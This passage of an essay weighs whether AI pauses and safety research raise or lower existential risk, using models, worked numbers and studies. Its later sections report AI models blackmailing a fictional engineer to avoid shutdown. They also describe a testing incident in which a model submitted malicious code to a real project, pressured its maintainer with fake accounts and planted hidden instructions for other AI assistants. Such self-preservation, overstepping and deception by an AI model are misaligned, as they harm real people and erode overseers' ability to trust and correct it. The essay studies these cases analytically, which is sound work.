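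The natural dangers on his list add very little. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) cites an estimate that natural catastrophes have less than a one-in-870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. AI would have to protect mostly against dangers that people create, and it can make some of those worse. The biosecurity experts, for example, expected it to make epidemics much more likely unless companies and governments added safeguards.

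Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the most careful version of the argument for speed. They suppose that the hazard rate, the probability of a catastrophe in a given period, depends only on how advanced technology is. A world that stops developing then keeps its present hazard rate forever, so a catastrophe is eventually certain. If the world went back to 1924 and repeated the past century over and over, one of the nuclear standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe. The world can avoid this only by reaching a level of technology at which the hazard rate falls toward zero. Getting there faster means spending less time at each dangerous level along the way, so it lowers the total risk even if the danger increases for a while.

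Technology might never become that safe on its own, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a government that can give up some consumption to reduce the danger. As a society gets richer, an extra unit of consumption matters less and survival matters more, so the government spends more on safety. The hazard rate can then rise and later fall, as pollution sometimes does when countries develop. The abstract of the newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025), concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

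The result depends on two conditions that may not hold for AI. One is that all technology speeds up together, including protective technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety tools improve at a fixed pace while everything else accelerates, and the probability of long-term survival falls from above zero to zero. Speeding up AI alone could be closer to that example than to balanced growth.

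The other condition is that the danger comes from being at a certain level of technology, which they call state risk, and not from moving between levels, which they call transition risk. They find that speed has an ambiguous effect on transition risk. Losing control of a new kind of AI is largely a transition risk, since it depends on how well prepared people are when they build it. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of destroying humanity each year and advanced AI would end them. The chance that these dangers destroy humanity before AI arrives is 9.5% if it takes 100 years and 4.9% if it takes 50. If the AI itself carries a 10% risk either way, the faster path is safer, but if hurrying raises that risk above 14.4%, the slower path is.

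Some models include the benefits of growth as well as survival. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how long a society should keep using AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value, and the society should tolerate much more risk if AI also helps people live longer. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the risk of extinction rises with consumption, and a planner for whom extra consumption loses value quickly would almost never choose transformative AI. Tom Houlden's summary of *The AI Dilemma* for non-economists extends Jones's model to include pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, and in the corrected version some pause is best in some cases. The models therefore can't show that speed is generally safer, though Trammell and Aschenbrenner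 show that standing still forever is not safe.

In a discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an early version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, Carl Shulman objected to the idea that wealth brings safety. He argued that countries that fear conquest will pay for wars and dangerous technology however rich they are. If he is right, growth improves safety less than the model implies, and the model leaves out cases such as an AI race between rival states.

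Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) gives a way to estimate the harm from delaying artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most things people can. As Bostrom describes the model, a society should delay as long as another year improves the chance of a safe launch by more than that year's risk from other catastrophes. Ord's estimates imply about a 7% risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI over the next century, or roughly 0.07% a year. The table compares this with the other harms of a year's delay, for an AI risk of 10 to 20%.

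| Cost of launching a year later | How much AI risk the delay has to remove to make up for it |
|---|---|
| Deaths, at the 2.5% a year in Bostrom's 2026 model | about 2 percentage points |
| Deaths, at the actual rate of 0.8% a year | less than 0.8 points |
| Another year of exposure to other existential catastrophes | about 0.07 points |
| A later start on settling space, as in Bostrom's 2003 paper | less than a ten-millionth of a point |

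If the AI risk is 10% and safety research removes a tenth of it each year, the first year of delay removes one percentage point, enough to make up for any of these losses except the one in the top row. If research removes only a hundredth of the risk, the delay removes 0.1 points, which still outweighs the danger from other catastrophes but not the deaths. The loss of protection that Cowen emphasizes is therefore a scenario worth taking seriously, but on these figures it is fairly small.

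### Ways a pause could backfire

In the scenarios so far, the only harm from delay is lost time, but a pause could also make AI itself more dangerous. Bostrom's 2026 paper lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. For example, governments might add paperwork while doing nothing about the real risks, or the public might dismiss later warnings after an early pause that seemed pointless. He measures none of them, so the case for each depends on how plausible it is.

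The most familiar worry is that only careful developers would stop. Cowen thinks international agreement is out of reach, citing the failure to revive the World Trade Organization or end the war in Ukraine. He asks why Americans should wait for a "more Chinese" version of the problem of aligning AI with human values. Bostrom notes that the leading developers are only a few months ahead of their rivals, so none can pause alone for long without losing its lead.

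The danger of slowing down depends on how different the rivals are. Suppose a careful company's system would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and a careless rival's would carry 20%, and the careful company has an 80% chance of finishing first. The overall risk is 12%. If the careful company pauses and lowers its risk to 8%, the overall risk falls to 10.4%, as long as the pause doesn't change its chance of finishing first. The pause does more harm than good only if it raises the rival's chance of finishing first by more than about 13 percentage points. That could easily happen if one company stopped for a year, but it is much less likely if all the leading companies stopped together.

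Another worry is that computing power would build up during a pause. If chips and algorithms kept improving while developers trained no new models, AI systems could suddenly become much more capable when the pause ended, with no time to learn from weaker ones. If available computing power doubled every year, for example, developers would have eight times as much after a three-year pause. Bostrom also imagines a pause that lasts until people can run dangerous systems on ordinary home computers, which no government could control.

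The effect may be smaller, because AI developers buy many of the most advanced chips, so a pause that reduced their demand would probably slow chip development too. Governments could also lift the limits gradually. If rivals keep training models throughout the pause, they use computing power that would otherwise accumulate, so a critic can't count both the rivals' progress and the build-up at full size. Both scenarios are plausible, since companies compete and chips improve, but nobody has shown that either would outweigh the extra safety research that a pause allows.

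Bostrom doesn't oppose every pause. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he favors moving quickly until it exists and then waiting for months or perhaps a few years before releasing it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, writes that critics might compare this advice to catching a falling knife, because stopping slightly too early or too late could be disastrous. The danger also depends on who does the pausing:

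| Who pauses | How it might go wrong | What would limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company, using up its lead | A careless rival catches up | The pause ends when a rival catches up, and the rival might agree to stop as well |
| One government, by law | An exemption moves AI work to the military, or the ban lasts too long | The law could permit systems that meet safety standards, though these are hard to write |
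| Many governments, by treaty | Some cheat, or enforcement creates a dangerous concentration of power | A fixed end date, with inspectors checking that the largest AI centers are idle |

### Whether a delay can be undone

A society that delays AI can still build it later, but nobody can reverse an extinction. This is a strong reason to wait if waiting makes a safe launch more likely. However, the loss is also permanent for people who die during the delay.

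A delay could also become permanent. Bostrom compares a society that keeps postponing superintelligence to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. The people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer another few decades of caution, because younger people with the same preference would replace them as they aged. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, and that the danger is greater when a single government or international body controls the decision. Even then, later generations could reverse the decision if they were free to. A ban would be hardest to reverse if the government enforcing it became a lasting dictatorship.

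Very long delays become harder to justify as the other risks add up. At 0.07% a year, a century of waiting would expose humanity to about a 7% chance of some other existential catastrophe. A wait that removed nearly all of a 10% risk from AI would still be narrowly worthwhile for somebody who counts future generations, but for nearly everyone alive today it would be no better than a permanent ban.

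## Ways AI safety work could raise the risk

Safety work could also do harm without delaying anything. It might speed up AI development, inspire people to found AI companies, give false reassurance, add examples of bad behavior to the text that models learn from, deliberately produce dangerous models, or make AI more useful to a dictator. Researchers can examine how several of these harms begin, whereas nobody has any evidence of a god who punishes his own worshippers.

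Some of the harms come from particular projects and others from safety work in general, and a funder should respond to them differently. If one way of training chatbots speeds up AI, the funder can pay for other safety work instead. If all successful safety work helps dictators, that is a reason to doubt the whole field. Critics sometimes show that one project did harm and conclude that the whole field does.

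### Making AI more useful

The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a model, a separate program learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the model to produce answers the program rates highly. The safety researcher Paul Christiano began developing the method in the mid-2010s, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

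Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has also written a book on neural networks, concludes in his 2025 work on artificial superintelligence, *ASI existential risk*, that alignment methods bring dangerous AI closer because they make AI easier to sell. In his account, earlier chatbots often produced offensive text, but reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made ChatGPT polite enough for users, journalists and governments. ChatGPT became one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history, which helped to set off a race among companies to build more powerful systems.

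The size of this effect is uncertain. In the comments on Christiano's 2023 post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic estimated that ChatGPT added about $10 billion to that year's investment in AI, out of a total of $200–500 billion, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks.

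Christiano and the critic disagreed most about what would have happened without RLHF. Christiano thought that training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that somebody would eventually have adopted RLHF anyway. The critic argued that Microsoft had used the next best method for its Bing chatbot, which became notorious in early 2023 for its hostile replies, and that the result was a product Microsoft could not have sold.

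Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the risk from AI is 10% and safety research removes a tenth of it each year. Losing a week of research then adds about 0.02 percentage points to the risk, and losing 16 weeks adds about 0.3 points. Even 0.02 points is 200 times the one-in-a-million reduction from a single project in the earlier examples. If RLHF caused the whole speedup, and we ignore anyone earlier AI would save from disease, RLHF was worth developing only if it lowered the risk in other ways by more than the speedup raised it.

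Nielsen doubts that it did, because he thinks the main danger is the power that AI gives people, whether or not anyone loses control of it. An aligned system might refuse to design a deadly virus, but other people will build systems that don't refuse, or will remove the safeguards. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who used a few hundred dollars of extra training to make an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. In *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen compares aligning an AI system to making matches safe. But societies protect themselves from fire mainly through building materials, detectors and fire codes, and as of 2014 Americans spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety.

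A reader in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *ASI existential risk* replied that outside defenses of this kind give only temporary protection, whereas an aligned superintelligence could protect people permanently. That may be true, but it assumes that the people who control the superintelligence would use it to protect everyone.

Nielsen also weakens his own argument by calling most alignment work "market-supplied safety", meaning that companies pay for it because customers want well-behaved products. If that incentive is strong enough, companies would have done most of this work without a safety movement. Safety researchers would then deserve less blame for speeding up AI, but also less credit for making it safer.

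Nielsen wants people to keep working on safety, but suggests asking whether their work makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds the rest of society's capacity to govern AI and defend itself. This is a test for choosing between projects, and plenty of AI safety work passes it, including research on treaties and on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

### Companies that began as a precaution

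Warnings about AI may also have helped to create the companies that build it. Someone who believes that superintelligence is coming, and that careless people might build it, may start a company to build it first. That company then gives its rivals a reason to hurry.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose founders warned that human-level AI could damage society if people built or used it incorrectly. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that counted advanced AI among its main concerns, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In 2021, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and made safety its stated purpose. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had gotten many people interested in artificial general intelligence, helped the AI company DeepMind find funding, and been crucial to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been exaggerating, since Yudkowsky is one of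 the industry's fiercest critics.

Other evidence is weaker. The LessWrong forum post *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* suggests that a blogger's 2014 essay on destructive competition influenced several leading companies, but their founders could have admired the essay without starting the companies because of it.

Christiano, while defending RLHF, said that the strongest argument for harm was that people motivated by safety had helped to train language models at all. He was one of those people. But we can't know what would have happened without OpenAI and Anthropic. Google researchers had already published the design behind today's language models in 2017, so another company, perhaps a less careful one, might have built something like ChatGPT a little later. Nielsen, who attended OpenAI's founding meeting and declined further involvement, wonders whether working on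 superintelligence is the only way to help create a good future, though he has little confidence in the path that OpenAI and Anthropic are taking.

The record therefore shows that concern about AI contributed to the race, but not how much. The evidence is strongest against investing in AI companies in the name of safety and against telling people that the careful side must win a race. People can warn about AI without doing either, though they can't control what listeners do.

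### False reassurance

Safety research can make people feel safer than they are. A company might train a larger model that scores higher on safety tests, and the company or a regulator might then relax some precaution. If the tests were measuring something other than safety, the risk goes up.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether popular safety tests measure anything besides general ability. They combined each of 26 chat models' scores on a dozen tests of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge into a single capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation in the test scores. They then calculated how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tended to do worse on safety. Ren and colleagues counted anything below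 40% as low. For comparison, the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages (researchers use it to study how to supervise advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
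| TruthfulQA | The model avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | The model gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | The model treats different groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | The model avoids harming people and seeking power in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | The model doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |

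A test with a high correlation can still be useful, because a model that knows more will repeat fewer misconceptions. But its score can't show that safety research achieved anything, because building a larger model would have raised the score too. A company can then advertise ordinary progress as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". On the tests in the bottom two rows, more capable models score worse, which would alarm a company that tracked them.

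Later work found another way for a test to mislead. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own model Claude, sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to prevent a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to fix this. Training Claude on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI resists temptation lowered the rate of misbehavior in Anthropic's tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

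However, training on scenarios that resembled the test did not reduce misbehavior in a separate set of automated checks. Anthropic used this kind of training on a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than Anthropic's later models. Anyone who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved.

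Kutasov and colleagues had more success training on conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. This worked as well on the blackmail scenarios with a small fraction of the training text, and it also improved behavior in the broader checks. Because the conversations differ so much from the test, a good score after this training is better evidence that the model has changed.

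Funders could use Ren and colleagues' measure to choose projects. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that pays only for work whose measured correlation with capability is below a set limit. This would exclude some safetywashing, but Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a test is good. A test that ranked models at random would easily fall below the limit.

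The evidence that tests can mislead is strong, but the later steps are less well documented. Neither study describes a company that dropped a precaution because of a misleading score. This harm also comes only from poor tests and too much trust in them. If researchers stopped working on safety, companies would still release models and would know even less about them.

### Writing about dangerous AI

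In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. That text includes science fiction about murderous robots and research papers about AI that deceives its makers. A model might learn from them that AI systems behave this way, and then behave this way itself when a user addresses it as an AI. The AI researcher Alex Turner warned about this in 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, and asked for experiments.

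In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch that differed only in their training text about AI. Each was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers then asked the models, as AI assistants, to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of situations. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. Some questions matched documents that the researchers had used AI to write for the experiment. Others came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

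| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The second row is evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes models somewhat worse. But the filter removed about 9% of the text, including news and science fiction, so most of the effect may have nothing to do with AI safety research. In the third row, training on about 5.5 billion extra tokens of stories and articles about bad AIs made the model only slightly worse, and only on the matching questions. That is more text than 130,000 long AI takeover scenarios of 40,000 tokens each.

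The good examples had a much larger effect, and it lasted through post-training. Afterward, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about bad AIs also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behavior may be easier to train out of a model that has already learned to recognize it.

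These models were far smaller than the leading ones and were tested only on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tried the same documents on a larger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. One version trained on 230,000 documents about good AIs, another on the same number about bad AIs, and a third on neither. All three then trained on mathematics and programming, without any safety training. Their scores on multiple-choice questions fell in the expected order, but were closer together than in the earlier experiment. In more realistic conversations, the two versions trained on the documents behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the third. When the models carried out tasks as agents, the average differences disappeared.

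The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about losing control of AI, had expected something like this. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training shapes a model far more than pretraining does, and that anything the group writes is "a drop in the ocean". It describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which documents about Claude cheating on tasks made it cheat more, until simple post-training removed most of the effect. If the group is wrong, it would have companies filter the training text, which seems much more practical than asking everyone to stop discussing the danger.

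A reader objected that a model may fall back on characters from its pretraining in situations its post-training didn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues think this happened in the blackmail scenario. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, but the test asked it to act on its own. They suggest it treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in stories do. It misbehaved more often when the AI in one of the scenarios had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

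Anthropic said it believed the original source of Claude's blackmail threats was internet text that "portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to a public statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The experiments support this explanation less directly than they support good stories as a remedy, since such stories might help whatever the cause was.

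Two other findings make the general mechanism more plausible. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that a model's internal representations of character traits form very early in pretraining and survive post-training. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on tasks also misbehaved in other ways. The wider misbehavior disappeared when the model was given documents that separated cheating from being bad in general.

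Text about AI can affect a model's behavior, but the evidence that safety writing makes advanced models dangerous is weak. The harm can also be repaired with little loss of ability. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding good examples lowered average scores on ordinary ability tests by two to four percentage points.

Safety researchers also deliberately build misaligned models to study them, as Tice and colleagues did with the model they trained on text about bad AIs. A far more capable model of this kind could escape, or someone else could learn from it how to build another.

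### Whoever controls the AI

If safety researchers succeed, powerful AI will do what its operators want, and some operators may want to rule everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe a dilemma in *Misalignment or misuse?*. An AI that exceeds humans at every kind of intellectual work might take power for itself if it has the wrong goals. If it reliably pursues its operators' goals, they could use it to take power, for example by manipulating a population into accepting them as leaders. They couldn't do this with an AI that ignores instructions, so this catastrophe requires some success at alignment.

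Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that the size of this tradeoff depends on circumstances. They think many current alignment methods, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, but they argue that some possible methods would not. They recommend work on making AI more robust, on limiting what an AI can do even if its goals are bad, and above all on good governance.

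Safety work that makes AI more likely to be controllable raises the total risk only if controllable AI is more dangerous than uncontrollable AI. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40% chance that powerful AI will be uncontrollable. Uncontrollable AI causes a catastrophe 20% of the time, and controllable AI lets somebody establish a permanent dictatorship, which we treat as equally bad, 5% of the time. The total risk is 8% + 3% = 11%. If safety work reduces the chance of uncontrollable AI to 30%, the risk of dictatorship rises to 3.5%, but the total falls to 9.5%. If controllable AI led to dictatorship 25% of the time, the same work would raise the total from 23% to 23.5%.

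Deliberate misuse is the most general of the harms, since it applies to nearly all work that makes AI easier to direct. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that bad actors could use any technique for shaping a model's values. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns about such misuse of alignment methods but rejects a halt to the research. Without safeguards, criminals and terrorists could use AI more easily, and errors by highly autonomous systems could do enormous harm. These are good reasons to continue the research, but a censor could still use the results. Preventing that takes laws and institutions that limit what any one company or government can do with AI, and work on those is also AI safety work.

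### Almost getting it right

In an essay on "near misses" on his website, Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik warns that an AI that learns human values almost correctly could cause suffering on an astronomical scale. An AI that is indifferent to people might kill everybody and fill the world with machinery that feels nothing. One that came close to sharing human values might fill it with conscious beings but get something essential wrong, such as whether they are happy.

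He compares the effect of alignment research to a Laffer curve, in which tax revenue rises and then falls as tax rates increase. On this view, a little alignment research could increase expected suffering by turning complete failures into near misses, and a lot could reduce it again by turning near misses into successes. In the invented example below, an indifferent AI causes 1 unit of suffering, a near miss causes 100, and a success causes none and creates 100 units of happiness.

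| Amount of alignment research | Indifferent AI | Near miss | Success | Expected suffering | Expected happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 5% | 5% | 5.9 | −0.9 |
| Some | 50% | 20% | 30% | 20.5 | 9.5 |
| A great deal | 10% | 5% | 85% | 5.1 | 79.9 |

Someone who cares only about preventing suffering should oppose the research if it is likely to stop at the middle row, but someone who also values happiness should support it at every stage. The disagreement therefore depends partly on ethics and partly on unknown probabilities.

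Near misses have a small precedent. In 2019, OpenAI researchers training a language model on human feedback accidentally reversed the sign of its reward, and the model learned to write fluent text of the kind that people had rated worst. They noticed and corrected the mistake, which did little harm because the model could only produce text. A superintelligence with the same error might prevent anyone from correcting it, but it is unknown whether a serious error could survive all the testing before release.

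*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), by Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor, describes superintelligence as both a possible cause of suffering on an astronomical scale and a possible protection against it. Sotala and Gloor consider such outcomes comparable to extinction in severity and probability, and argue that people with many different values share an interest in preventing them. Someone who shares Tomasik's worry could work on making AI systems fail harmlessly instead of opposing all alignment work.

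### Choosing a project or dropping the field

The six mechanisms differ both in how good the evidence is and in how much safety work they affect.

| How the harm could happen | Evidence so far | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods make AI more useful and speed it up | Good for RLHF and ChatGPT, but estimates of the speedup range from 1 to 16 weeks | Work that mainly improves AI products |
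| Concern about AI leads people to found or fund AI companies | Founders, funders and their public statements, but no way to tell what would have happened otherwise | Building or funding AI companies as a precaution |
| Safety tests give false reassurance | Strong that many tests mislead, weak that this has caused harm | Poor tests, and relying on them |
| Writing about dangerous AI shapes models | Controlled experiments, but mixed results in larger models | Leaving such text in the training data without good examples |
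| Researchers build misaligned models | They do build them, but the danger from small ones is slight | Experiments on highly capable models without precautions |
| Controllable AI helps a dictator, or nearly aligned AI causes suffering | Mostly argument, with one small precedent for a near miss | Most work that makes AI easier to direct |

The harm that affects most of the field has the least evidence, and the best-supported harms come from particular kinds of work. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that postponing an AI failure makes it worse. Their argument also applies widely, but only for people who accept that AI will eventually fail whatever anybody does.

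Even if safety work as a whole did more harm than good, some of it could still be worth funding. Suppose that 30 out of 100 projects speed up AI and each cause 2,000 deaths on average, while the other 70 each save 500 lives. Together, the 100 projects cause 25,000 more deaths than they prevent. A funder who can tell which projects are which should still fund the 70 good ones. If nobody can tell them apart, a project chosen at random causes a net 250 deaths on average, and the funder should spend the money elsewhere.

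A critic who wants people to drop the field therefore has to argue that people can't tell the harmful projects from the others. They can try to by asking Nielsen's question about who gains power, measuring a test's correlation with general capability, and checking models in situations they haven't trained on. None of these methods is reliable, but in the example, a funder only needs to cut the share of harmful projects from 30% to less than 20% for the average project to save lives.

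## Whether evidence breaks the symmetry

A funder needs evidence to tell helpful safety projects from harmful ones, and a critic or an advocate needs it to show that two opposite scenarios are not equally likely. People in this debate often confuse evidence about whether an AI catastrophe is more probable than its rivals with evidence about whether a given kind of work makes it less probable. Someone could be certain that AI is the greatest danger humanity faces without knowing how to reduce that danger.

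The probability of an AI catastrophe affects a project's net benefit only indirectly. It limits how much risk the project can remove, and many projects plausibly remove a share of the risk instead of a fixed amount. Suppose a project is equally likely to remove or add a hundred-thousandth of the risk. If the risk is 5%, the project changes it by one in two million either way, and if the risk is 10%, by one in a million. Evidence that the risk is 10% instead of 5% therefore doubles both the possible benefit and the possible harm, and the expected effect stays at zero.

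Proof that a safety method works wouldn't show that AI should come before pandemics or nuclear war, since the risk the method reduces might be small. The surveys that rank AI above other catastrophes cover how probable respondents think the danger is, but not whether safety work reduces it.

### How an observation breaks a tie

An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio.

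A project with a 50% chance of raising the risk to 8 billion lives by one in a million, and a 50% chance of lowering it by the same amount, saves nobody on average. Suppose a researcher then observes something that would happen 60% of the time if the project helps and 40% of the time if it harms. The ratio is 3 to 2, so the credence that the project helps rises to 60%, and the average gain is 1,600 lives. A second, independent observation with the same ratio brings the odds to 9 to 4, which raises the credence to about 69% and the average gain to about 3,100 lives.

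| What the researcher observes | Odds that the project helps | Credence that it helps | Average lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something equally likely either way | 1:1 | 50% | 0 |
| One thing with a ratio of 3:2 | 3:2 | 60% | 1,600 |
| The same thing, in two reports | 3:2 | 60% | 1,600 |
| A second thing that partly repeats the first, and so adds only 6:5 | 9:5 | 64% | 2,300 |
| A second, independent thing with a ratio of 3:2 | 9:4 | 69% | 3,100 |
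| One thing with a ratio of 3:2 and another with 2:3 | 1:1 | 50% | 0 |

Modest evidence can also help people with imprecise credences. Suppose the committee's credences that the project helps run from 40% to 60%, so its members' estimates of the average effect run from 1,600 lives lost to 1,600 saved. One observation with a likelihood ratio of 3 to 2 moves the range to 50% to 69%, and no member still expects harm. A second, independent observation with the same ratio moves it to 60% to 77%, and every member expects to save at least 1,600 lives. This works only if the members agree on the ratio. If some of them think the observation is just as likely either way, the range gets wider instead.

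Independence is also hard to establish. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, warn that handing safety research over to AI agents could produce catastrophically misleading arguments that a system is safe. One reason they give is that errors in different studies tend to be correlated, because studies share assumptions and methods, AI agents share training, and human researchers share biases. Someone who starts at even odds and treats ten studies, each favoring a hypothesis by 3 to 2, as independent will end up 98% confident in it. If the ten contain only two studies' worth of separate information, they should be only 69% confident.

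### A test that reached real people

The best-documented recent evidence about how AI systems behave comes from an accident. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, asked several of them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network in a hacking exercise. AISI deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Its *Incident Report* (2026) counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of 43 runs.

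UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst run. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise, then created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The attack failed, and the institute found no real-world harm.

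One explanation is that Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. On long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The investigators took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it about the situation.

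After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. After sixteen, it still attacked in every run. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked even though, when asked, they said the attack would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in something like motivated reasoning. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But a human who uses an assistant would have the same file, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the file is no reason to favor either explanation. Every clearly invalid argument the investigators recorded supported the conclusion that allowed the model to finish its task,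 namely that the maintainer was simulated.

They then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether the incident was a fluke.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
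| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The right-hand column shows why a low figure isn't always reassuring. GPT-5.5 never attacked, but mostly because it couldn't find a way. Opus 5.5 held back for better reasons, but Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of its runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. You would expect a clean record from a well-behaved model and also from one that recognizes tests, so the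 record alone does little to distinguish them. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

### What the incident shows about extinction

Developers and skeptics drew different lessons. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) quotes Anthropic's first statement, which stressed the need to discuss how to evaluate capable agents safely. After studying the transcripts, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The software developer Simon Willison wrote in August that the attacks were "entirely unsurprising" to him, given the open internet and the missing safeguards. The institute asked people to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance", according to The Record.

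Willison's reaction is reasonable, but the incident is still evidence. It shouldn't change his mind if he already expected models to attack strangers when nothing stops them, but someone who expected models to respect the limits of a task even without safeguards has to revise that belief.

The incident still falls far short of human extinction. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was probably trying to complete its assignment, not to gain power for itself, though they admit that its motives are hard to determine. Their experiments covered only hacking exercises. The maintainer never accepted the code, and the institute's security team noticed within days that something was wrong.

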